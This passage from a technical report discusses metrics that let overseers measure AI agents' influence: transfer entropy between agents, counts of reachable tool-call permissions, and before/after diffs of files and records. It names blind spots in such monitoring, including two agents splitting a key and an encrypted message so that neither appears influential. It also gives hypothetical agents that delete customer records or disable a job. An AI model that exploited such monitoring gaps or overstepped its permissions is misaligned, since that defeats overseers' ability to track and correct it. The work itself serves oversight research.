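For example, if a ten-token reply has a log probability of −20 bits when the estimator conditions on $Y$'s messages and −32 bits when it doesn't, the score is 1.2 bits per token. Because the estimator is already trained on language, it can compute a score from even one short conversation.

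Goodall and colleagues mainly used LLaMA 3.2-3B, a small model, in tests on four kinds of text.

| Text | Comparison | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 generated dialogues | Influence of flexible speakers / of rigid speakers | 0.52 / 0.46 |
| 300 chats about donating to charity | Persuader on listener / listener on persuader | 1.70 / 0.05 |
| 133 counselling sessions | Therapist on client, in poor sessions / in good sessions | 1.62 / 0.76 |
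| 325 essay claims with two premises each | Synergy of real premises / of randomly chosen premises | 0.32 / 0.51 |

In the first test, the gap is small compared with the standard deviation between conversations, which is almost 0.4. More importantly, GPT-5-nano wrote each dialogue in a single response, from a prompt that specified which speaker was rigid, so there weren't two agents to influence each other. Goodall and colleagues present the test only as a check that the measure reacts to conversational style, but it also shows that semantic transfer entropy can reach half a bit per token between two characters written by one model.

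The charity chats involved real people. The persuader's messages predicted the listener's better than the reverse in 98% of conversations, and two other estimators agreed on the direction. However, the paper's regression table, which codes the role of the person whose words are being predicted, has the opposite sign. Scores are 2.24 bits per token lower when that person is the listener. One of the labels is probably reversed, so anyone relying on the direction should check the code.

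Higher scores in those chats didn't go with more donations (p = 0.84), and scores were lower in chats where the persuader told a personal story. The measure therefore tracks how well one person's words predict another's next words, not whether the listener is persuaded. In counselling, sessions that experts rated as poor scored about twice as high for influence from therapist to client, although there were only 23 such sessions.

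For the essays, Goodall and colleagues split the information that two premises give about a claim into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Synergy is the information the premises provide only in combination. On average, one premise supplied 0.836 bits per token, the other 0.819 and both together 1.343. With 0.633 bits of redundancy, synergy comes to $1.343 - 0.836 - 0.819 + 0.633 = 0.321$. But premises taken from unrelated essays had more synergy, 0.51 bits. Goodall and colleagues attribute this to their definition of redundancy, which counts any remaining joint information as synergy when neither premise is informative alone. Positive synergy is therefore weak evidence that two premises work together in an argument. Redundancy is better evidence, since it was 0.63 bits for real premises and 0.12 for unrelated ones.

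### How far to trust the mask

Blocking attention to $Y$'s messages doesn't remove all of $Y$'s influence on the prediction. The estimator can still use $X$'s earlier replies, which it processed with access to $Y$'s messages. The score leaves out any influence that reaches the prediction through those replies.

The mask can also inflate a score. In the essay test, Goodall and colleagues deleted the withheld premise from the text. When they masked it instead, the information from a single premise rose from 0.84 to 6.68 bits per token, and the average synergy changed sign. They attribute this to the length of the text and argue that it can't affect semantic transfer entropy, which compares two conditions of equal length. But by their own definitions, the masked essay scores also compare two masks on the same text, so equal length doesn't rule out the effect. Part of any drop in probability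 may come from the gap itself, because language models train on text without gaps. An analyst could test this by masking an irrelevant passage of the same length and measuring how far the probability falls.

The estimator's architecture also matters. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom*, blocked attention to other agents' messages in three models. This removed essentially all the measured influence in two of them, but about a fifth remained in the third, which also passes information forward through recurrent layers. An attention mask on such a model would not fully withhold $Y$'s words.

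Goodall and colleagues did not test the method with tools or in a software environment, and applying it to an agent's tool results raises new problems. The estimator would have to predict what software returns, and untrained models did badly at this in the tests by Li and colleagues. Dividing by the number of tokens also distorts comparisons. A call that selects one of eight known files carries three bits, but if the file is 200 tokens long, that is 0.015 bits per token. A call that determines whether a one-token reply is "sent" or "failed", with even odds, carries only one bit but scores higher, at one bit per token.

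In *CASPIAN*, Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) estimate transfer entropy between agents through messages, shared memory, tool outputs and execution, using compressed summaries of each. They call the result causal only in the sense that one agent's activity helps to predict another's. They estimate influence only on other agents, not on things outside them such as a customer's record.

### Groups of agents

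*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studies groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents that never exchange messages. Each agent guesses a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round, all ten learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth, so they need to take different roles to succeed.

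Riedl compared three prompts, with 200 groups for each. One contained only the rules, one also gave each agent a persona, and one added an instruction to think about what the others might do. Riedl used time-delayed mutual information, which measures how much information the group's present state gives about a later one and, unlike transfer entropy, doesn't condition on the target's own past. From it, Riedl calculated how much of the information that two agents' current guesses give about their next ones is available only from both current guesses together.

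Because the runs were short, Riedl had to simplify the data. The main analysis sorts guesses into two bins, which gives 16 combinations of two agents' present and next values. A robustness check stops at 15 rounds, so each group provides 14 transitions for those 16 combinations. Three bins give 81 combinations. Empty combinations tend to inflate information estimates, so Riedl also shuffled the guesses and subtracted the typical estimate from the shuffled data.

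About 32% of groups had significant synergy on this test. On a second test, which checks whether the group's total error predicts its own next value better than the individual guesses do, only about 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Riedl's combined p-value across the groups was nevertheless below $10^{-16}$. A few extreme groups can make a combined p-value this small, so it shows little about how common the effect is.

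The shared feedback is a common cause, since every agent receives "too high" at the same moment. Riedl used two baselines to remove its effect. One subtracts each agent's linear trend over time, and the other subtracts the behaviour of simulated agents that follow a simple search rule and never coordinate. With three bins, these baselines lead to opposite conclusions about which groups had synergy.

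| Prompt | p-value after removing time trends | p-value after removing uncoordinated behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Persona | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Persona and thinking about others | 0.991 | 0.025 |

Riedl trusts the second baseline more, because it removes what independent agents would do with the same feedback, and calls the effect of the third prompt fragile when the data are this sparse. Success rates didn't differ significantly between the prompts. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses the study to argue that claims that a team is more than the sum of its parts need this kind of test. Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so differences between them can be interpreted as causal, but links between particular agents can't, because Riedl didn't manipulate any single agent's guesses.

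### Two lamps

Researchers dispute what transfer entropy measures, even with unlimited data. *Information Flows* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) bases its criticism on the exclusive-or rule, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A button that flips a lamp works this way. Suppose the lamp starts on or off at random, and an agent presses the button at random half of the time.

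| What the analyst knows | Information about the lamp's next state (bits) |
|---|---|
| The agent's past presses | 0 |
| The lamp's past states | 0 |
| Both | 1 |

The transfer entropy from the agent to the lamp is one bit, which is the information gained by adding the presses to the lamp's past. But an analyst who started with the presses would gain the same bit by adding the lamp's past. James and colleagues conclude that the bit comes from the two series jointly, and that it is wrong to attribute it to the agent, as transfer entropy does. They define information flow as information in one series that is caused solely by the other's past. Transfer entropy includes both this unique information and the synergistic information that comes from the two series jointly. Directed information has the same flaw because it is essentially a sum of transfer entropies.

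For an overseer, one bit is arguably the right value here, because an agent that can see the lamp can set it however it likes. The agent's empowerment over the lamp is also one bit when the analyst knows the starting state. According to *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017), a later measure, intrinsic transfer entropy, leaves out the synergistic part. It would be zero for this lamp, so it would miss the agent's control.

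The second example by James and colleagues is more worrying. It can be pictured as two agents who each have a switch on a staircase, with a lamp that is on when exactly one switch is up. If both agents set their switches at random, the transfer entropy from each agent to the lamp is zero, although either could change the lamp by moving its switch. Conditioning on the other agent's switch gives each agent one bit, for a total of two bits of influence over a lamp with only one bit of uncertainty. The same thing happens when one agent posts a random key and another posts a message encrypted with it. Neither post alone predicts the decoded text, so an overseer who checked the agents one at a time would find no influence.

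Conditioning can also hide real influence. If two agents always send an engineer the same warning, each agent's messages add no information once the analyst conditions on the other's. Both agents then score zero, even if the engineer acts on every warning.

### Shared prompts and changed messages

Suppose two agents have the same prompt, which contains a list of departments, each drawn at random from eight. One agent contacts the departments in order, and the other does the same one step later. The first agent's last action identifies the second agent's next action, so the transfer entropy is three bits per step, although the agents can't see each other. Conditioning on the prompt reduces the value to zero. Semantic transfer entropy can do this when the estimator's input text includes the prompt. But the text doesn't include the agents' shared training, which can lead two copies of a model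 to the same answer independently. Goodall and colleagues say that a causal reading of their measure requires that no hidden factor drives both speakers.

A language model's training doesn't solve this problem, because it also consists of predicting what came next. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) analyses language models with directed information and identifies next-token prediction with Granger causality. In this statistical sense, one series causes another if its past improves the forecast of the other. Bai distinguishes this from the effect of an intervention.

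The remedy is to change one agent's message and see how the other responds. This is easier with language-model agents than with websites because the receiving agent's state is mostly its transcript, which an analyst can restore exactly before editing one message and running the model again. Keeping the rest of the transcript fixed also resolves the staircase example, because the other agent's switch then stays in the same position.

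Batra and colleagues tested groups of three copies of the same model on 2,400 questions. The agents answered, read each other's responses and revised. Because agents also change their answers when left alone, a control condition had them revise for the same number of rounds while seeing only their own responses. To find out when an agent's answer changed, the researchers forced it to answer immediately after reading, before it wrote any reasoning. In Qwen3.5-9B, this early answer already matched the eventual new answer in 65.4% of the changes that followed debate, compared with 22.3% in the control. The gap was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B (52.4% compared with 35.4%).

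They also edited the messages, leaving only the other agents' answers, only their reasoning, or nothing. They measured how far each version moved the receiving agent from its own previous answer towards the other agent's. Reasoning had more effect than a bare answer overall, but the effects varied between models. The same text also had a different effect when the prompt attributed it to the receiving agent instead of another one. A log of the original debate contains none of these comparisons, so we can't tell from it which part of a message changed the answer. Debate also made unanimous wrong answers more common, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points over the control, so agreement between the agents is weak evidence that each reached the answer independently.

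### Influence exerted and influence available

Like effective empowerment, transfer entropy describes only what an agent did, even when the data are plentiful and the analyst has ruled out common causes. In the following example, four agents work with a database that receives one new customer record at a time. A record disappears only if an agent deletes it.

| Agent | Transfer entropy to the records (bits per record) | Influence available (bits per record) |
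|---|---|---|
| Can't delete records | 0 | 0 |
| Can delete records but never does | 0 | 1 |
| Deletes every new record | 0 | 1 |
| Deletes a random half of new records | 1 | 1 |

The last agent's score shows that it has some influence over the records, because an agent can't exert influence it doesn't have. The other three agents all score zero, so their scores don't distinguish the agent with no access from the one that deletes everything. If an administrator withdrew the third agent's permission to delete, its transfer entropy would stay at zero, although every new record would then survive.

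## Counting the tool calls an agent can reach

Transfer entropy is zero both for an agent that can't delete customer records and for one that deletes every record it sees. An overseer could tell the two apart by reading their permissions, and tool-call reachability makes that check numerical. It is the set of tool-and-target pairs, such as writing to the sales calendar, that an agent's permissions let it act on, directly or through earlier calls. The analyst counts these pairs, including any the agent never uses, without needing recorded runs or transition probabilities.

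### The link to empowerment

Salge and colleagues derive that, in a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. If each pair of tool and arguments leads to a different outcome, the agent's empowerment over a single call is the logarithm of the number of pairs.

Most tools don't fit the assumption that each tool-target pair has one distinct outcome. If two tools do the same thing to the same target, there are more pairs than outcomes, so the logarithm of the count is too high. It is too low when one tool can do many things to a target. For example, an email tool accepts any text, so its capacity can be thousands of bits, but the count includes each address only once. The logarithm of the count is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on empowerment.

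Ignoring the text is also the count's main advantage. A file counts as one target no matter how much the agent can write in it, so storage no longer far outweighs the agent's influence over customers.

The logarithm of the count also gives the empowerment only for a single call. Suppose an agent has 17 targets, each call permanently changes one of them, and the analyst records only which ones have changed. With two calls, the agent can change none of them, any one or any two, which makes 1 + 17 + 136 = 154 outcomes, or 7.27 bits. With 17 or more calls, it can change any combination, which makes $2^{17}$ outcomes, or 17 bits. In runs that long, the number of targets equals the empowerment in bits, so it makes sense to report both the count and its logarithm.

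### From permissions to a number

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the tools that the harness will run for the agent, including those that only read.
2. For each tool, list the targets it can change, such as calendars, folders or accounts.
3. Add the pairs that earlier calls unlock, for example by returning a credential.
4. Check whether the new pairs unlock anything further, and continue until nothing new appears.
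5. Report the number of pairs, its logarithm and the lists behind them.

The result is a closure, a set that further calls can't enlarge. If $R_0$ contains the pairs the agent starts with, and $U(R_k)$ contains the pairs that calls in $R_k$ can unlock, the analyst repeats

$$R_{k+1} = R_k \cup U(R_k)$$

until $R_{k+1} = R_k$. This always ends if the full list of tools and targets is finite. Reading tools belong in $R_k$ because reading can unlock something, but the count includes only pairs that change a target.

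Suppose an office assistant can write to 2 calendars, 5 email addresses and 10 folders. One folder holds a credential that the company has granted the assistant for updating 40 customer accounts, which give it no further access. The company later adds a shell, which can run any command and has network access.

| Permissions | Pairs | Logarithm (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 calendars, 5 email addresses, 10 folders | 17 | 4.09 |
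| The same, plus the credential for 40 accounts | 57 | 5.83 |
| The same, plus a shell with network access | No final number | None |

Because of the logarithm, the credential's effect depends on how many pairs the agent already has. The 40 pairs it adds are worth 1.75 bits for the assistant, but would be worth only 0.06 bits for an agent that already had 1,000 pairs.

The analyst also needs a rule for steps that depend on a person. If the assistant can ask an administrator for more access, the closure could include everything the administrator controls. It is clearer to include only what the assistant's calls unlock automatically and to list separately anything that depends on a person.

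Approval requirements raise the same problem. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents. Three command-line or developer agents ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files, while four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. If the office assistant needs approval for every email, the analyst could report 52 pairs that the assistant can use alone and 57 that it can use with approval.

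### Existing inventories

Security researchers have come closest to the closure. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a permission graph, in which a link from a user to a calendar means the user may access it. The agent has its own links, which let it use resources on a user's behalf. *SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security research, describes the "blast radius" of an action. One version of this is the set of all resources that a user or agent can access in such a graph. It is meant to show how far the effects of a malicious action could spread.

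Other work records the information needed for the first two steps. The harness in *Agentao* (2026) records whether each tool is read-only and whether it requires confirmation. Its read-only mode blocks every tool not marked read-only, which would reduce the office assistant's count to zero. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark for agents, marks which of its tool servers can create, update or delete things. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a graph that connects an agent to its tools, long-term memory and actions so that an auditor can trace how a risk spreads.

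Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields of information for each agent, but described the available actions without counting their targets. They found that 8 of 13 agents for business workflows update records through connections to customer databases, and that all five browser agents click, type and navigate. They relied on public information and didn't test how the agents behave.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) surveys a much larger set of 177,436 tools on 19,388 public servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the agent. The last group, which Stein calls action tools, made up 36% of the tools and 65% of downloads. Human checkers agreed with 81% of the labels.

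Stein reports that the number of public tools rose from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. An agent can use only the tools that someone connects to it, so this increase doesn't mean that any one agent could do 36 times as much. Stein also counts an email tool once, whether the agent may write to five people or to anyone. Downloads show how often people installed a server, but Stein cautions that they don't show how often agents called its tools.

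Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, rated individual applications by reading their code, which avoids the cost and risk of running them. They chose ten applications built with AutoGen, a popular framework for agents, and three researchers scored each one on five attributes. Two of these correspond roughly to tools and targets:

| Level | Actions | Environment |
|---|---|---|
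| Lower | Conversation only | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power |
| Middle | A fixed set of tools | A container that protects the host machine |
| Higher | Any code | Both the internet and the host machine |

None of these studies presents its inventory as a substitute for empowerment. The case for using a count that way therefore rests on the deterministic argument, which is exact only when each pair always leads to one outcome that no other pair shares.

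### Tools that can do almost anything

Cihon and colleagues gave 8 of the 10 applications the highest level for actions and the other two the middle level, so the scale does little to distinguish them. This is partly because their scoring rule gives an application the highest level unless its code explicitly turns off code execution. The ratings for actions were also the least consistent of the five. The raters' agreement was 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.64 for all the attributes together.

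Tool-call reachability has the same ceiling. The office assistant's shell can send a request to any server that will accept one. If the analyst counts the shell as one tool acting on one sandbox, the total rises from 57 to 58, or 5.86 bits. The shell then appears to add the least of any tool, even though it extends the assistant's reach more than any other. If the analyst instead counts every IPv4 internet address as a target, there are 4.3 billion targets, or 32 bits, and every agent with an unrestricted shell would get almost the same value.

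This matters because general-purpose tools are popular. Stein classifies 14% of public tools as general-purpose, meaning they give access to open environments such as the web, but they account for 45% of downloads. The label is uncertain, since human checkers agreed with it only 72% of the time. Stein concludes that tracking tools will reveal less and less about where companies use agents if the trend continues. The survey suggests also tracking published "skills", which are workflows for combining tools on a particular task.

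Agents can also gain tools after the analyst has finished counting. Twenty of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues documented support MCP, which makes new tools easy to connect. Stein found signs of help from an AI coding agent in 62% of new public MCP servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. He warns that a survey of public tools will stop being useful if agents build their own as they need them.

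A company can make the list finite again by restricting the shell. Without network access, the shell can change only what is in the sandbox. If it can also reach three approved servers, the analyst can add whatever the agent's account may change on each of them. The list therefore depends as much on the environment as on the tool. A container alone isn't enough, since AutoGen's default container protects the host machine but still allows internet access.

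### How the tools are split up

Even a short, finite list can give different totals for the same permissions. The office assistant has one tool for writing to its 2 calendars. If a developer replaces it with separate tools for creating, moving and deleting events, the 2 tool-calendar pairs become 6, and the total without the credential rises from 17 to 21. Changing what counts as a target can have a larger effect. If each of the 10 folders holds 100 files and the analyst counts files instead of folders, the total rises from 17 to 1,007, or 9.98 bits.

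In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a benchmark of office tasks, agents can reach more than 18,000 tools but see only two, one that searches for tools and one that runs them. Most of the 18,000 are individual functions of services such as Azure and GitLab. Counting the visible tools gives one bit, and counting the tools behind them gives about 14 bits. The larger number isn't necessarily a better measure, because the benchmark often has several slightly different tools for the same action. GitLab, for example, has one tool that searches everything and another that searches issues.

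The closure includes the hidden tools, since the search tool unlocks them, but it doesn't remove duplicates. The analyst can merge tools that make the same kind of change to the same target, but then has to decide whether moving an event and deleting it are the same kind of change.

Counting the calls an agent actually made has the same weakness. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) gave agents four tools for searching a database of linked facts. In one version, the agents called the tools directly, 18.4 times per question on average. In another, they called the same tools from code they ran through a shell, averaging 45.1 database calls per question in 6.8 shell calls. An analyst who counted shell calls would conclude that the second group made about a third as many requests as the first, when it made more than twice as many.

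These problems matter less when an analyst compares one agent before and after a change in its permissions. If the lists stay the same, removing the credential always removes 40 accounts. Comparing two companies' agents requires agreement on a list of effects and a size of target, such as a folder or a file.

### Permission and competence

Two models behind the same harness have the same reachability, even if one of them can't work out how to use the tools. Stein similarly distinguishes the actions that tools let an agent take from its ability to pursue a complicated goal, which depends partly on whether the underlying model can choose suitable steps. In the WebArena login runs, for example, an agent that couldn't see its previous step never logged in, although it could reach the password.

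One way to include competence is to replace each pair with the chance that the agent would succeed if it tried. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a measure of a person's power, developed by Heitzig and Potham, that has this form:

$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C(g)^{\zeta}.$$

$C(g)$ is the probability of attaining goal $g$ when pursuing it, with a discount for goals that take longer. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1 in the original version, so one goal that is certain to be attained counts for more than two goals that each have a probability of 1/2.

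If we treat each of the office assistant's 57 pairs as a goal and assume the assistant always succeeds, the formula gives $\log_2 57 = 5.83$ bits, the same as the plain count. If the assistant updates customer accounts correctly only half the time, and $\zeta = 2$, each account contributes 0.25 instead of 1. The sum then falls to 17 + 10 = 27, and the result falls to 4.75 bits.

This version loses the main practical advantage of counting, because the analyst has to run the agent on every kind of task to find its success rates. Success rates also reflect only the mistakes that stop an agent from doing what it was trying to do. An assistant that often overwrites the wrong account would score lower, although an overseer might worry about it more. The plain count is still useful for describing what a company has permitted, whichever model it installs.

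### Weighting by reversibility or consequence

The formula also gives every goal the same weight, because it must give the same result when the goals are renamed. An agent that can edit 17 draft folders and one that can pay money from 17 bank accounts both have 17 pairs. An analyst can weight each pair, but the ranking then depends on what the weight measures.

Suppose one agent can send messages to 10 colleagues about office events, and another can edit the bank details of 10 employees. Nobody can unsend a message, but a wrong one does little harm. The payroll system keeps every old entry, so anyone can reverse a change, but a mistake that nobody notices before payday sends someone's salary to the wrong account. The table scores each target from 1 to 3 and sums the scores.

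| Measure | Messaging agent | Payroll agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 10 | 10 |
| Total weighted by difficulty of undoing | 30 | 10 |
| Total weighted by consequence | 10 | 30 |

Reversibility is easier to check than consequence, because one can try to restore the old state in a copy of the system. Consequence is usually closer to what an overseer cares about, but it requires a judgement about harm, which comes from several sources in existing scores.

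| Source | What receives the score | Who or what assigns it | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer's rubric | An action's scope, reversibility and visibility to others | Reviewers | 0 to 3 each |
| Model ratings | The risk of one tool call | Claude | 1 to 10 |
| A survey of workers | The occupation that a tool supports | People in that occupation | 0 to 100 |

The blogger petermccannstrain proposes the rubric in *Tools Give Models Hands*. For reversibility, 0 means that the action changes nothing and 3 means that there is no dependable way to undo it. The blogger intends the rubric to lead two reviewers to the same number, but the low agreement on actions among Cihon and colleagues' raters suggests that this can be difficult even with three levels.

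The model ratings come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. It estimates that only 0.8% of the calls were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The sample includes only calls that agents made, so it omits permissions they never used. Anthropic says the risk scores are more meaningful for comparing actions than as absolute values.

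Stein weights tools using a US government survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or finances. A language model matches each tool to a work task, and existing tables link the task to an occupation, so the tool's weight describes the occupation as a whole. Stein notes that tools for high-stakes occupations often support their less serious tasks, such as processing medical images rather than authorising prescriptions. An image-processing tool would therefore get the weight assigned to doctors.

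The two sources can rate similar actions differently. Stein places a tool for executing financial trades in the high-stakes group, whereas Claude gave a group of calls that traded cryptocurrency an average risk of 2.2 out of 10. Claude could see the context of each call, which may explain the lower score, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether such trades were real or simulated. Claude rated calls that retrieved patients' medical records higher, at 4.4, although these calls change nothing. A count of only the calls that change something leaves them out, so an analyst who cares about privacy needs a separate count of what the agent can read.

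Adding the scores is also a problem because the levels only rank targets by seriousness. On a scale from 1 to 3, an agent with four trivial targets scores 4, and an agent with one very serious target scores 3. If the same levels are worth 1, 10 and 100, the totals are 4 and 100. Neither scale is more correct. The logarithm of a weighted total also no longer measures information in bits.

Instead of adding scores, an analyst can report how many pairs fall into each level. If the calendars, folders and customer accounts all keep earlier versions, the office assistant has 52 pairs whose changes someone can undo and 5 pairs, one for each email address, whose effects nobody can undo. Five more addresses would raise the total count by less than a tenth but double the number of irreversible pairs.

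## Measuring influence over files, records and other lasting artifacts

An office assistant with permission to change 57 targets may change none of them, or it may change one setting that a whole company relies on. Its permission count is 57 in both cases, but an analyst can tell the cases apart by looking at persistent artifacts, which are the files, records, code commits and messages that outlast a run. Empowerment research has a similar approach, in which the channel from an agent's actions can end at one chosen object instead of the whole world.

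### Object empowerment

Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi, in *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*, call this version object empowerment. They divide the state of the world into the agent, a tool, an object and everything else. An "object sensor" reads only the object's state, $S_O$, and object empowerment is the capacity of the channel from a sequence of $h$ actions to that reading:

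$$\mathcal{E}^h_O(s) = \max_{p(a^h)} I(A^h; S'_O \mid s).$$

In a deterministic world, this is again the logarithm of a count, the number of states the agent can put the object into within $h$ steps.

One test of the idea uses a 10-by-10 grid where an agent has to move a can to a waste bin. The agent can push the can with its body or with a broom, which can also push it sideways when the can is diagonal to the agent. It can also use a picker, which sticks to the can so the agent can carry it and swing it around. Averaged over all states, with a horizon of three steps, the agent has 0.23 bits of empowerment over the can without a tool, 0.28 with the broom and 0.52 with the picker. The averages are low because in most states the agent is too far away to affect the can. When the tool is next to the can, a single step gives up to 1 bit with the broom and 3 bits with the picker, which corresponds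 to eight possible positions of the can.

Ordinary empowerment over the full state can't distinguish the tools at one step, because it also counts the tool's positions, and both tools have equally many. At longer horizons it can even be higher for the broom, because an agent with a broom can leave the can behind, which creates more arrangements of agent, tool and can. Object empowerment was higher for the picker on average at every horizon that Rasheed and colleagues report. An agent with the picker also learned the task faster, in 15,555 practice episodes on average compared with 52,872 for the broom, although the shortest solution was two steps shorter with the picker.

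Rasheed, Polani and colleagues extend the measure to a list of objects in *Object Empowerment-Driven Tool Selection in Reinforcement Learning* by treating the objects' states as one joint state. In one grid, a magic wand can destroy a boulder and a door. If the agent has time to destroy both, there are four possible outcomes, so its empowerment over the pair is 2 bits. If it has time to destroy only one, there are three, which gives 1.58 bits.

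For a language-model agent, the list could be a customer database, a code repository and a mail server. This replaces "the world" with something an analyst can write down. The starting state still matters. One of these grids has more than 70,000 states, and the agent's average empowerment over a tree that it can chop down is 0.00000004 bits, because in almost every state it can't reach the tree in time. Its empowerment is 1 bit when it stands next to the tree with an axe. An average over every possible state of a company's systems would be just as uninformative, so the analyst should calculate empowerment from the agent's starting state.

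The value can also change once the agent has acted. An agent at a closed door with a key or an axe has 1 bit of empowerment over the door, because it can either clear the way or leave it blocked. If it unlocks the door, it still has 1 bit because it can lock the door again, but if it chops the door down, it has none. Rasheed's doctoral thesis, *Object Empowerment* (2026), uses this difference to define persistence, which the key has and the axe lacks. A tool is persistent if the agent always ends up in states where the tool gives it some influence over the object, and no further use of the tool can take the agent out of those states. A weaker version requires only that some course of action leads to such states.

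An agent that has deleted a customer's record can no longer affect it, so its empowerment over the record is zero, although the customer's loss is permanent. Measuring object empowerment at the end of a run would therefore miss irreversible changes like this, which usually worry an overseer most. The overseer has to calculate it before the agent acts or compare the record before and after.

### Comparing stores before and after a run

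Calculating object empowerment for a company's software still requires transition probabilities and a maximum over everything the agent could do. Comparing artifacts before and after a run requires neither, because the analyst records only what happened. The horizon for this comparison is a calendar date.

The analyst first lists the stores to watch, then decides for each one what counts as an item, which differences to ignore, and what would show that someone else uses it.

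| Store | Item | Differences to ignore | Signs of use by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database | One record | Automatic timestamps | Queries from other programs |
| Code repository | One line of code | Generated files | Programs that import the code |
| Shared folder | One file | Backup copies | Reads from other accounts |
| Mail server | One sent message | Delivery notices | Replies and forwards |

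The analyst then copies the stores before the run and again afterwards, once any reset is complete. Comparing the copies gives three lists: items found only in the second copy, items found only in the first, and items whose contents differ.

Some of these changes have nothing to do with the agent, so the analyst needs a second run of the same length without it. Suppose a nightly job archives 30 old support tickets, and the agent deletes 20 tickets, 5 of which the job would have archived. With the agent, 45 tickets change, and without it, 30 do. Subtracting the counts gives only 15. Comparing the final contents of the two runs correctly gives 20, because a deleted ticket differs from an archived one. This comparison also catches changes that the agent prevented. If the agent had only switched off the nightly job, 30 tickets would differ between the runs, although none of them changed in the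 run with the agent.

An analyst can easily run a copy of the system without the agent. A live system has only one history, so the analyst has to estimate what would have happened without the agent, for example from the same weekday in earlier weeks. But a copy has no other users, so the analyst needs the live system to check later, say after 30 days, which changes remain and which other programs use them.

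### Forty files and one line

Suppose agent A writes 40 files to a shared folder. After 30 days, 4 of them still exist, and no other program has read any of the 40. Agent B changes one line in a configuration file that 12 services load at startup. After 30 days, the change is still in place.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Items changed | 40 | 1 |
| Changes that remain after 30 days | 4 | 1 |
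| Share of changes that remain | 10% | 100% |
| Programs that load a changed item | 0 | 12 |

Agent A ranks first on the number of changes and the number that survive, while agent B ranks first on the share that survive and the number of dependents (other programs that use the result). Most overseers would want to hear about agent B first, because a mistake in its one line could stop 12 services, while agent A's 40 files could all disappear without anyone noticing.

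The counts match object empowerment only under simple conditions. Agent A had 40 bits of empowerment over the folder on the first day if it could write or omit each file independently and the analyst ignores what the files contain. Its empowerment over the folder's state 30 days later depends on why the other files disappeared. If a cleanup rule always keeps the same 4 files, the agent has 4 bits. If each file instead has a 10% chance of surviving, about four files still typically remain, but each file is a noisy channel with a capacity of 0.055 bits, for a total of 2.2 bits.

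Adding services that depend on the same choice doesn't increase an agent's capacity. If agent B's line can take one of two values, the 12 services together have two possible conditions, so the agent's capacity over all of them is 1 bit. It would be 12 bits if the agent could set each service separately. Capacity reflects how many choices the agent has but leaves out how many services each choice affects, which the overseer in this example cares about.

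Finding the dependents also takes judgement. A backup program and a virus scanner both read every file in the shared folder, but neither would behave differently if the files' contents changed. Counting them would wrongly give agent A two dependents. A better test is to change the artifact in a copy and see which programs act differently. Influence can also pass through several steps. In one of the grids of Rasheed and colleagues, a boulder stands behind a locked door. An agent that has yet to pick up an axe gains some empowerment over the boulder once the horizon reaches seven steps, which is enough to fetch the axe, clear the door and push. In the same way, agent B's line may affect customers who never deal with any of the 12 services directly. The analyst has to decide where to stop following the chain.

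### Benchmarks that score the final state

Many benchmarks for language-model agents already compare states before and after a run, but they use the comparison to decide whether the agent completed a task. According to *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), benchmarks such as τ-bench and AppWorld check the final database because different sequences of tool calls can correctly satisfy the same request. *ClawsBench* (2026) scores office agents on five simulated services by checking, for instance, that emails went to the right recipients and files moved to the right folders. It gives partial credit and deducts points for unsafe actions.

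*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) comes closest to the procedure described here. It has 224 tasks set in replicas of the messaging service Slack, the file store Box, the project tracker Linear and Google Calendar. Every run starts from an identical database in its own isolated space, so a second run without the agent is unnecessary. The benchmark copies all the tables before and after the run and lists the rows that the agent added, deleted or altered. The agent fails if it makes even one change that the task's rules don't cover, apart from changes to fields such as automatic timestamps.

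Of the nine models tested, DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, passing 76% of the tasks, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, passing 29%. These rates don't measure influence, because an agent fails a task whether it does nothing or completes the task but also deletes an unrelated folder. The lists of changed rows used for scoring would distinguish these two cases, so a researcher studying influence could count the unexplained changes in the failed runs instead of discarding them.

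The replicas also leave out some effects that an overseer would care about. Pysklo and colleagues treat internal side effects such as notifications as irrelevant because the agent can't see them, which makes sense for scoring tasks. But if an agent invites 200 people to the wrong meeting and deletes the event a minute later, the calendar tables end up as they began, even though those people may still have received an email.

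*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* replaces the real database with a language model that infers the final state from the record of the run, and a second model judges that state. This makes tasks easier to build, but the inferred state is a weak basis for measuring lasting change. If a tool returns "ok" without saving anything, the first model could wrongly infer that the data was saved, whereas a snapshot of a real database would show that nothing had changed.

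### Whether agent-written code gets in and lasts

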